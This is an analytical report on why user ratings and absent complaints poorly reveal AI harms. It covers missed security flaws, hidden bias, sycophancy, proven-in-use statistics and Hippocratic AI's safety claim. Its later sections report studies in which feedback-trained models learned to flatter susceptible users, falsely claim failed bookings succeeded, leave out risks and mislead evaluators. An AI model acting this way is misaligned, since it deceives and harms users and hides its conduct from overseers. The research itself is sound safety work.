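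Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, also asked developers what they thought of their own code. They hired 44 professionals and gave each of them two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to open a secure connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail program working, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no program was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew that security would count.

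After each task, the developers said whether they believed they had solved it securely. On the connection task, one of the 22 with Copilot and three of the 22 without it thought they had not. On the Gmail task, the numbers were two and five. The experiment shows that professionals can miss serious flaws in code they have just finished, with or without AI. It doesn't show that Copilot made anyone overconfident, because the differences between the groups are small enough to be chance. Copilot ran on GPT-4o at the time. A stronger model may leave fewer flaws, but developers who missed these would probably miss the ones that remain.

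The same difficulty arises with ordinary reading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage. The evaluators had three minutes to reach a verdict, using the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students judged programs in the same way, with ten minutes for each.

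Wen and colleagues ran the test before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. They used two versions of RLHF for the reading task and one for programming. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted as right.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward built for this task | 41% | 65% |
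| Reading, reward from general chat preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The model had barely become more accurate, so it seemed to have learned to persuade. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found another explanation in the code. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and the program that assigned rewards did not receive the passages. A model can't learn to answer correctly under those conditions, which may be why it learned to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used general chat preferences and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the sign of learned persuasion disappeared. They tested only that version and did not repeat the human study.

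The before-and-after comparison is therefore poor evidence about normal training. The "before" column is still informative, because it depends only on how well people judged the answers they saw. On the reading task, they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, compared with the 50% they would have accepted by guessing at random.

### Unequal treatment

Most users see only the answers they receive. If an assistant steers a woman towards a stereotypically female job, she can't know what it would have told a man with the same record.

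In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students each write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduate's profile was the same for every student except for the name and pronouns, which were male for some and female for others. Students worked without AI, with a neutral assistant, or with an assistant that had hidden instructions to favour gender stereotypes. Of the 42 students with the biased assistant, 30 (71%) recommended a job that fitted the stereotype, compared with 45% of those without AI and 39% of those with the neutral assistant. None of the 42 said yes when asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual in the suggestions.

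Hossain and colleagues introduced the bias themselves, so their result doesn't show how common it is in real products. But it is striking that nobody noticed a bias this strong. Each student wrote only one plan and had nothing to compare it with.

### Harm to someone else

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a pattern in which the assistant passed judgement on people in the user's life, calling them "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and telling the user what to do about the relationship. The people being judged had no chance to give their side. They may lose a partner or a friend without ever learning that an AI assistant had a part in it.

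An assistant can also mislead the people who read what it helped to write. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 others to judge the writers from the text alone. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. A developer would therefore have seen no sign of a problem in the writers' ratings, and the readers had no reason to suspect that their impressions were false.

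### Slow changes in belief, skill and dependence

Some Claude users had the assistant write their romantic messages. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more in which Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. The users sent the messages nearly unchanged and came back for the next one. Each message was what the user had asked for, so there was no single answer to complain about. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

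Opinions can shift unnoticed too. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports two experiments that Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team ran with more than 2,500 participants. People wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty while an assistant offered to complete their sentences, always favouring one side. Their views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had tried warning people about the bias before and after, "and nothing helped."

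*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible reason, based on interviews with 19 people who had written with AI and records of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers often took up an AI suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas. They still felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

In one experiment, most shoppers did not notice when a chatbot was selling to them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". Among those who used an ordinary search page, 22% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would give. When a chatbot was told to push those titles, 61% chose one, and only 22% of that group reported any bias. When it was also told to hide the promotion, 41% chose a sponsored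 book and 15% reported bias. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who searched.

These experiments measured people around a single task, so they don't show whether small shifts add up over months of use. They suggest that a user would be unlikely to report such a shift.

People also misjudge how much an assistant helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 trial by the AI evaluation group METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks could involve AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer.

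That slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, so programmers who feel faster today may well be right.

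The finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up has held up better than the finding that AI slows programmers down. METR (2025) already thought that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than the slowdown. In a survey that METR (2026) published the following May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

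Reduced effort may explain part of the error. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people accurately predicted how long simple tasks would take them alone, but underestimated how long the same tasks would take with AI. AI saved them no time but made the work feel easier. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people are generally unaware of how often they turn to AI for simple tasks, which makes dependence hard to report. This evidence is about time and effort, and none of these experiments tested whether anyone had lost a skill.

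### Harm to the judgement needed to notice it

Developers can usually see a security hole they missed once a colleague points it out, but a person with a delusion of persecution may decide that a colleague who questions the delusion is part of the plot.

Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' stories of persecution or their belief in a grand spiritual identity. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The researchers could usually measure only the risk, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. But some users did act on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Users who rated conversations of this kind mostly gave them a thumbs-up.

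### Do these harms surface eventually?

An expert, a relative, a journalist or a statistician may notice a harm that the user cannot see. How well this works depends heavily on the kind of harm.

It works best for errors that an expert can check. Mousavi and colleagues had two reviewers read every working program, and the reviewers agreed almost perfectly about what was wrong. Copilot also did fairly well as a reviewer. When the researchers asked it to improve the connection programs, it fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified security protocol, although it overlooked several faults in the Gmail programs. Most of the delay in finding such errors is therefore the time before anyone reviews the code.

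Statistics are slower and less specific. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes 2025 surveys in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work, while logs showed that their code took much longer to review. By May 2026, logs from 22,000 developers showed bugs and incidents growing several times faster than individual output. A manager could learn from these statistics, after about a year, that something was wrong, but not which code to fix.

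Testers can find unequal treatment before a product is released if they compare its outputs. Hossain and colleagues had their assistant write 1,600 career plans by itself, half with biased instructions and half with neutral ones. It recommended stereotyped jobs in 74% of the plans with biased instructions and 35% of the others. In *GLEaN* (2026), ordinary people who saw the combined outputs of an image generator recognised the bias, and their belief that AI treats groups equally fell. But an auditor has to choose what to compare. An audit by gender won't reveal a bias about age, which can persist for the life of the product if nobody thinks to check for it.

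Complaints about harm to someone other than the user have no typical delay, because they depend on whether the injured person learns that an AI was involved. For example, someone whose partner left on Claude's advice would need to see the conversation to know that Claude had advised it.

When a harm develops slowly, waiting can make it harder to detect. Measuring AI's effects on people requires a comparison with people who work without it, and such people are becoming scarce. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR called the results unreliable six months after the trial began. In a full year of Anthropic's rated conversations, up to late 2025, signs that users were giving up their own judgement seemed to become more common. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude's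 users as a whole had changed or only those who left ratings.

When the harm affects the user's judgement, discovery usually depends on a relative, who may find out too late, as Sophie Rottenberg's family did.

### Why more ratings don't help

When users rate some kinds of answers more often than others, having people judge a sample of the unrated answers can correct the imbalance. This doesn't work for faults users can't see if the judges are also users, because they will miss the same faults. The error would remain even if every user responded.

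Let t be the share of outputs that are faulty, p the share that users judge faulty, and n the number of outputs that users judge. If users are a random sample, the average squared error from using their verdicts to estimate t is

(p − t)² + p(1 − p)/n

More feedback shrinks only the second term, the error due to chance. In the connection task, the two expert reviewers read the 22 programs written with Copilot and found that all were insecure, so t was 100%. Only one of the 22 developers recognised that their program was insecure, so p was about 5%. With 22 answers, chance alone could move that 5% by about nine percentage points. With 22,000 answers, chance could move it by only about 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be about 95 points too low.

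## Does an absence of complaints show that a system is safe?

A developer that receives no complaints about a harm may have a safe product, or it may have users who can't or don't complain. The absence of complaints is some evidence that the product is safe, and the strength of that evidence depends mainly on the reporting probability, r.

### The weight of silence

Suppose people use a system n times and a share h of those uses is harmful. Each use then leads to a true report with probability h × r. If the uses are independent, the chance that none of them leads to a report is

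(1 − h × r)^n ≈ exp(−n × h × r)

where exp(x) is e, roughly 2.718, raised to the power x. The approximation is very close when h × r is small.

Suppose a system has been used 100,000 times and no one has reported harm. One engineer believes that one use in a million is harmful, which would mean there has probably been no harm yet. Another believes that one use in 10,000 is harmful, which would mean about ten harms so far. The table gives the chance of receiving no reports if each engineer is right.

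| r | If 1 use in a million is harmful | If 1 use in 10,000 is harmful | Silence favours the safer view by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 36.8% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 0.7% | 140 to 1 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is the first chance divided by the second. Someone who first thought the two views equally likely would end up 52% confident in the safer one if r is 0.01, and more than 99% confident if r is 0.5.

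In a 2009 article on the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, the philosopher Elliott Sober uses the same ratio to measure the strength of evidence. By this measure the slogan is usually false. If a complaint would support the riskier view, the lack of one must count against that view, though perhaps only very slightly. But in one of Sober's examples, a fishing net has holes ten inches wide, so a catch with no small fish is no evidence about whether the lake contains any. Likewise, a lack of complaints through a channel with r = 0 is no evidence about whether the system is safe.

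The formula also assumes that users stay silent independently, but a single fault can silence all of them. Suppose that r is 0.5 but there is a 5% chance that the reporting form has stopped working. Silence now favours the safer view by only about 17 to 1. Further use without complaints can never push the ratio past 20 to 1, because a broken form would explain any amount of silence. A few complaints about trivial matters would be reassuring, since they would show that the form works.

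### An upper limit on the harm rate

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 article for surgeons, warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong. It recommends the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley set out in 1983. If none of n patients has had a complication, we can be 95% confident that the probability of one is at most about 3/n.

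To derive the rule, find the complication rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

exp(−n × h) = 0.05, so n × h = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and h ≈ 3/n

At any higher rate, the clean record would be even less likely. After 100,000 operations without a complication, the limit is 3 in 100,000.

This works because a surgeon who follows up every patient will know of every complication. A developer that relies on complaints has to replace h with h × r, and the limit becomes

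h ≤ 3/(n × r)

If r is 0.01, the same 100,000 uses give a limit of 3 in 1,000. Multiplying both sides by n shows that up to 3/r harms are compatible with receiving no complaints, however large n is. The limit is 300 harms if r is 0.01, and 50 if r is 0.06, the median for drug reactions in the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed.

If r is zero, an absence of complaints puts no upper limit on h. If r is unknown, it limits only the product h × r, and a dangerous system whose users never complain fits the record as well as a safe one. The analyst doesn't need an exact value of r, though. If there is good reason to think that r is at least 0.01, using 0.01 in the formula gives a limit on h that is, if anything, too high.

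*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, argues that people who have seen no events should make more use of what they already know. Its approach is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before the new data arrive. A count of zero carries so little information that the choice of prior makes a large difference. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average estimates of about 1/n and 1/(2n) from the same count of zero. The paper therefore recommends a prior built from all the available information, which for an AI system would include its test results. An analyst using complaints also needs a prior for r, which is usually harder to justify.

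### "Proven in use"

Engineers use the term "proven in use" for the argument that a system is safe because it has no recorded failures. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls assessing one such claim for the US nuclear regulator. A company argued that its software could go into new reactors because the software had run for four or five decades without a failure.

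Two standards set conditions for using a record of safe operation as evidence that a component is safe. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and ISO 26262 covers cars. Both normally require engineers to develop a component by approved methods, but allow a long enough record instead.

The required records are very long. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip maker's guide to the calculations, gives 30 million failure-free hours for a continuously running component at the second of the four safety levels in IEC 61508. This follows from the rule of three, since 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in 10 million hours requires three times that many hours without one. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the multiplier from 3 to 1.2 and the requirement to 12 million hours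 for the same failure rate. But its strictest level allows only one incident in a billion hours, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). That requires 1.2 billion hours without an incident, or more than three years for a million cars that each run for an hour a day.

None of these calculations includes r. They treat every failure as known, so the standards have to require good records separately. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence, which includes a formal system for collecting failure data, recorded hours of use and a history of firmware revisions. The system must also distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones. General Motors, for example, at first treated complaints about an ignition switch that could cut the engine as a matter of customer convenience.

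Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, state the condition more strictly, requiring that every failure be observable and that somebody record it. Analog Devices gives several reasons why this may not happen. A software fault can vanish before anyone reproduces it, and people are used to putting up with glitches. A backup system can hide a failure. Some units counted as in service may be spares in a storeroom.

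Schäbe and Braband test the argument on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They guess that hospitals had carried out about 50,000 treatments before the first incident, apparently without a fault. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with up to six overdoses in 100,000 treatments. The eventual total was six in an estimated 100,000. They assume that the manufacturer had a working system for handling complaints, and leave whether it did as a separate issue.

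### When the system or its use changes

One of the Therac-25's faults appeared only when the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. The danger therefore grew as they gained experience, even if the machine stayed the same.

A system with a good record can fail in a new setting. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and engineers cut back on testing it because it had worked well there. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, which produced a number the software could not handle, and its first flight failed in 1996.

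The standards are meant to prevent this. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* (2025) reproduces guidance from the body that publishes IEC 61508. Under this guidance, if the new conditions of use differ in any way from the old, engineers must show through analysis and testing that hidden faults are unlikely enough. Changes to the software are at least as serious. Schäbe and Braband say that a component usually has to count as a different one even after a bug fix.

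*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts that developers could use proven-in-use arguments for machine learning, but only if the software is identical and has a long history of use, such as a year or more. Few commercial AI assistants would qualify, because their developers retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its safety filters and connect it to new tools. On a strict reading, the history of use has to start again from zero after each of these changes.

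Frequent updates are less of a problem for a popular product than they might seem. If an assistant has 10 million conversations in a day with no reports of some harm, and the reporting rate r is 0.005, the upper limit on the harm's rate is about one in 17,000 conversations. Updates are a bigger problem for slow harms. A delusion that builds up over two months may begin under one version and lead to a complaint under the next, so a first month without complaints is almost no evidence about this kind of harm.

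A developer can reasonably argue that a new version is similar enough to the old one for part of the old version's record to apply to it. But the developer needs evidence from tests of both versions, because retraining can change behaviour unintentionally.

### Hippocratic AI's "zero incidents"

AI developers cite clean records as evidence of safety. OpenAI's list of possible grounds for trusting a model includes an absence of significant problems in user reports on earlier models. Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents phone patients for hospitals and insurers, makes a much more direct claim. In 2025, Fierce Healthcare's *Hippocratic AI lands $126M series C to expand patient-facing AI agents* quoted the chief executive's figure of more than 115 million patient interactions "with no safety issues". Under the heading *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, the company's website now lists over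 323 million interactions and "Zero" incidents of harm since the company began.

If Hippocratic AI would have learned of every harm, the rule of three puts the rate of harm at no more than about one in 108 million, which would be excellent. If it would have learned of only 0.5% of harms, the same record is compatible with up to 600 harmed patients. The web page doesn't define harm or explain how the company would find out about it. A patient who recovers badly from pneumonia after wrong advice on the phone could easily blame the pneumonia.

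The 323 million interactions also include many that could hardly hurt anyone, such as booking an appointment, so the limit for calls that involve medical advice must be looser. The total also spans several generations of the company's model, Polaris, which has reached version 6.0. An assessor who followed the industrial standards would not add together interactions from different generations.

The company's own tests provide the kind of prior information that Winkler and colleagues recommend. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) reports that nurses and doctors graded 307,038 test calls and found advice that could cause severe harm at a rate of 0.06% for Polaris 1.0, 0.10% for Polaris 2.0 and 0.00% for Polaris 3.0. According to Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the first two versions had handled more than 1.85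 million real patient calls. If the test rates held per call in real use, about 1,100 to 1,850 of those calls included such advice.

Patients may not have been harmed. Some would have ignored the advice or checked it with a doctor. The testers may have raised harder problems than real patients do, and the company may have corrected many of the errors before real patients encountered them. But suppose one in twenty of these calls did cause harm, affecting roughly 55 to 90 patients. If r were 0.01, there would still be a 40% to 57% chance of no recorded incidents. If r were 0.5, a clean record would be practically impossible. The "zero" is therefore strong evidence of safety only if the company would have heard about a good share of any harm.

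Hippocratic AI also says in *Built For Trust* that its live calls confirm that performance in the field matches its tests. If that was true of the first two versions, their clean record can't mean they never gave dangerous advice.

For later versions, the tests are better evidence than the lack of incidents, because the clinicians judge each call whether or not anyone complains. But the company has made only about 775,000 test calls. Even if none had contained a severe error, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 260,000, or about 1,250 severe errors in 323 million interactions.

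Hippocratic AI has other safeguards. Its agents don't diagnose or prescribe, they pass difficult calls to a nurse, and Polaris 6.0 has 142 "production monitors", presumably programs that check live calls. If the monitors catch most dangerous advice, r could be far higher than with patients' complaints alone. The company could strengthen its case considerably by publishing what share of known errors the monitors catch.

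### When silence is good evidence

Silence is most informative about harms that people notice at once and can easily report. Suppose an update makes an assistant reply in the wrong language in one conversation in a thousand. After 10 million conversations, 10,000 users will have encountered the fault. Even if only one in a thousand of them reports it, the developer should expect ten reports, and the chance of receiving none is about one in 22,000. A developer that receives no reports can therefore be confident that the update has no such fault, even without knowing the reporting rate r precisely.

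Some serious harms are hard to overlook. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, there is usually an injured person, a police report and a news story. The reporting probability is then close to 1, so the rule of three needs hardly any correction.

Silence is also good evidence when it follows a run of complaints. If users sent 40 complaints a week about a fault and none in the week after the developer released a fix, the earlier complaints show that people notice the fault and know how to report it. If the fix had removed only half the harm, users should still have sent about 20 complaints, provided that as many people were using the product and the reporting channel hadn't changed. The developer would still have to check that the fix removed the fault rather than making it harder to see.

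## Do users reward harmful answers, and what happens when models are trained on their ratings?

Users who rated conversations in which Claude endorsed their delusions mostly gave a thumbs-up. But most rated conversations with Claude get a thumbs-up, so this proves little without a comparison to the usual approval rate. Sharma and colleagues made that comparison in a second part of their study.

### Approval of conversations that could mislead the user

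Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, which allowed Sharma and colleagues to draw 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 for each full month. They had a Claude model classify every conversation for three risks, namely that it would distort the user's beliefs about reality, their moral judgements or their actions.

It graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, a moderate risk means, for example, that Claude went along with a questionable belief, and a severe risk means that it confirmed a delusion. For actions, a moderate risk includes a user regularly asking Claude what to do about significant decisions, and a severe risk includes a user handing over decisions in many parts of life.

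Over the whole period, 79.8% of rated conversations had a thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for each of the three kinds of risk.

In a few cases, the transcript also suggested that the harm had happened. Some users had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it, and they too approved of their conversations more often than average. Others had relied on Claude for a moral judgement or a message to someone they knew, and often regretted it. These users approved much less often than average.

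This last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the classifier used regret as one of the signs to find these cases. A user who sends a message Claude drafted and loses a friend over it shows no regret in the conversation unless they come back and tell Claude. The timing of the rating also matters. The same user might give the draft a thumbs-up when they first read it but a thumbs-down after the friend replies, and most people presumably rate an answer when they get it.

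Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users chose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic suspects, in its summary of the study, that they mostly rate conversations that stand out, so the data probably include too many of the best and the worst. A rating also applies to the whole conversation, so a user who gave a high rating may have liked a well-written cover letter and hardly noticed Claude's judgment of their boss.

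The most serious limitation is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask about a break-up may also rate more generously than people who ask about a bug. But the pattern was the same in every subject area, so differences in generosity between subjects can't be the whole explanation.

Timing could still account for part of the gap. Approval of all rated conversations rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same months. If every risky conversation had come from June to October 2025 and users had rated them like any others, about 83% would have had a thumbs-up, three percentage points above the average for the whole period.

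In the random sample of ordinary conversations, moderate risks to the user's actions were about fifty times as common as severe ones, while moderate risks to the user's beliefs were only about five times as common as severe ones. If rated conversations are similar, the approval figures mostly describe moderate cases, some of which were probably harmless.

The conclusion that best withstands these objections is that a high approval rate is poor evidence that these risks are absent. Sharma and colleagues, who presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argue that if users had noticed the risks and disliked them, the ratings should have reflected it, but they did not.

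### Why the rise during 2025 is hard to interpret

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk grew over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The sharpest growth roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the share climbed over several months, whereas a fault in the new models should have raised it immediately.

A shift in what users discussed explains some of the rise. Programming, where these risks are rare, made up less of the rated sample over time, and relationships and mental health made up more. But risky conversations also became more common within the six riskiest subjects.

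Signs that the user was vulnerable increased even more clearly. By November 2025, about 4% of rated conversations had signs of moderate vulnerability, such as acute distress. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people had become steadily more vulnerable. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or vulnerable users may have become more likely to leave a rating. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

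Better models could also have caused part of the rise. If Claude makes fewer simple mistakes, users have fewer reasons to click thumbs-down, and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of those rated. The monthly approval figures give a rough estimate of this effect. Of every 1,000 conversations rated in December 2024, 728 had a thumbs-up and 272 a thumbs-down. If the thumbs-up stayed at 728, the thumbs-down would have to fall to about 142 to match the approval rate of October 2025, leaving 870 rated conversations. If 40 of the original 1,000 were risky and none of those disappeared, their share would rise from 4.0% to 4.6%. Fewer complaints about mistakes could therefore explain a rise of about 15%, but not a doubling.

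A series of random samples would settle the matter, but the study has only one, from a single week in December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues also compared each subject's monthly popularity with how many of its conversations were risky. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This could mean that riskier conversations attract users, but it could equally mean very little, because any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated. Sharma and colleagues say they can't rule out other explanations.

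### Experiments with flattering advice

An experiment can provide the comparison that ratings lack by giving similar people different answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with advice about personal conflicts to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

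They first measured how common it was in 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of the cases on average.

In the first of two experiments that followed, 804 people read one of four such disputes, imagined they had written the post, and then read an AI answer. Some got GPT-4o's original answer, which took their side, and others got a version rewritten to say they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

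The table shows how the average answers of people who got the flattering AI differed from those of the other group.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

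On Cheng and colleagues' seven-point scale, the effect on people's belief that they were right was about two points for imagined conflicts and one point for real ones. The effect on making amends in a real conflict was only half a point.

The study, published in *Science* in March 2026, had more than 2,400 participants. They judged the flattering and unflattering AIs to be equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). The Decoder reports that neither a neutral tone nor knowing that an AI had written the answer made a difference.

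The main weakness of the live experiment is its comparison group, which talked to a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a chatbot that gave balanced responses, the experiment can't show how much the flattery raised people's confidence and how much the accusation lowered it. No one independently judged who had been right in the real conflicts either, so some participants who felt vindicated may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

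People rated the flattering answers only 9% higher, which is surprising given how harsh the accuser was. But a developer who A/B tested the two versions would have chosen the flattering one, because it scored higher on quality, trust and intention to return. The flattering version would have scored lower on whether users made up with their friends, which developers can't normally measure.

### How ratings become a reward

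A developer that only measures approval can misjudge a model. One that trains on approval can make the model worse. The training works as a loop:

1. Users talk to the current model, and some of them click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The developer turns the clicks into a score, called a reward. It often trains a second model, a reward model, to predict the score of answers that nobody rated.
3. The developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.
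4. Users get the new version, and the loop starts again.

The reward doesn't record why anyone clicked. If users give a thumbs-up both to working code and to flattery, training makes both more likely.

The loop can also teach a model to treat some people differently from others. In an invented example, 98% of users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 40% of the time, while the other 2% approve of honest answers 50% of the time and flattering ones 90% of the time. The table shows how much approval three ways of answering would earn.

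| How the model answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 79.4% |
| Flatteringly to everyone | 41.0% |
| Flatteringly only to the 2% | 80.2% |

Flattering everyone would greatly lower the model's score, so training would not teach the model to do that. But flattering only the susceptible users would raise the approval rate by v × g compared with honesty, where v is their share of all users and g is how much more often they approve of flattery than of honesty. Here that is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percentage points. The gain is positive however small v is. The developer would see approval rise slightly and would probably count it as an improvement.

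This works only if the model can recognise the susceptible users from what they write. Ratings from users are riskier than ratings from paid staff in this respect, because users often describe themselves at length, while the model usually has no information about which paid rater will judge an answer.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to do this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. They used a training method that can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the form in which companies usually have user ratings. Many other methods need a judgement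 of which of two answers to the same question is better.

The experiment had four settings, with 128,000 different openings in all.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
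| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that gives away their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful advice. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth, so they divided the users into two groups. Background notes implied that users in the first group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that users in the second were independent. The second group did not reward harmful advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the notes gave no hint that users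 in the first group were gullible.

### What the attempted remedies did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could have made a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful.

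The second remedy was to use another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training, regardless of their ratings. The researchers tried four versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often helped, but none was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false claim that a ticket was booked, which the traveller will discover at the airport. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it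 missed.

The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Since approval had risen during training, a developer relying on ratings and these tests would have seen a better-liked model that appeared just as safe.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

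### How far the simulated result applies to real users

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to approve of harmful answers. Testing such advice on real people would be hard to defend. In the advice setting, every simulated user who took the harmful action had a good experience and was pleased afterwards, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows how training on ratings that reward harmful answers can affect a model, but not how common such ratings are.

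They reply that a small minority is enough. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study of real people, but faults in the study's training code make it much weaker support. The Claude ratings now provide better evidence that some real users approve of conversations that led them to false beliefs.

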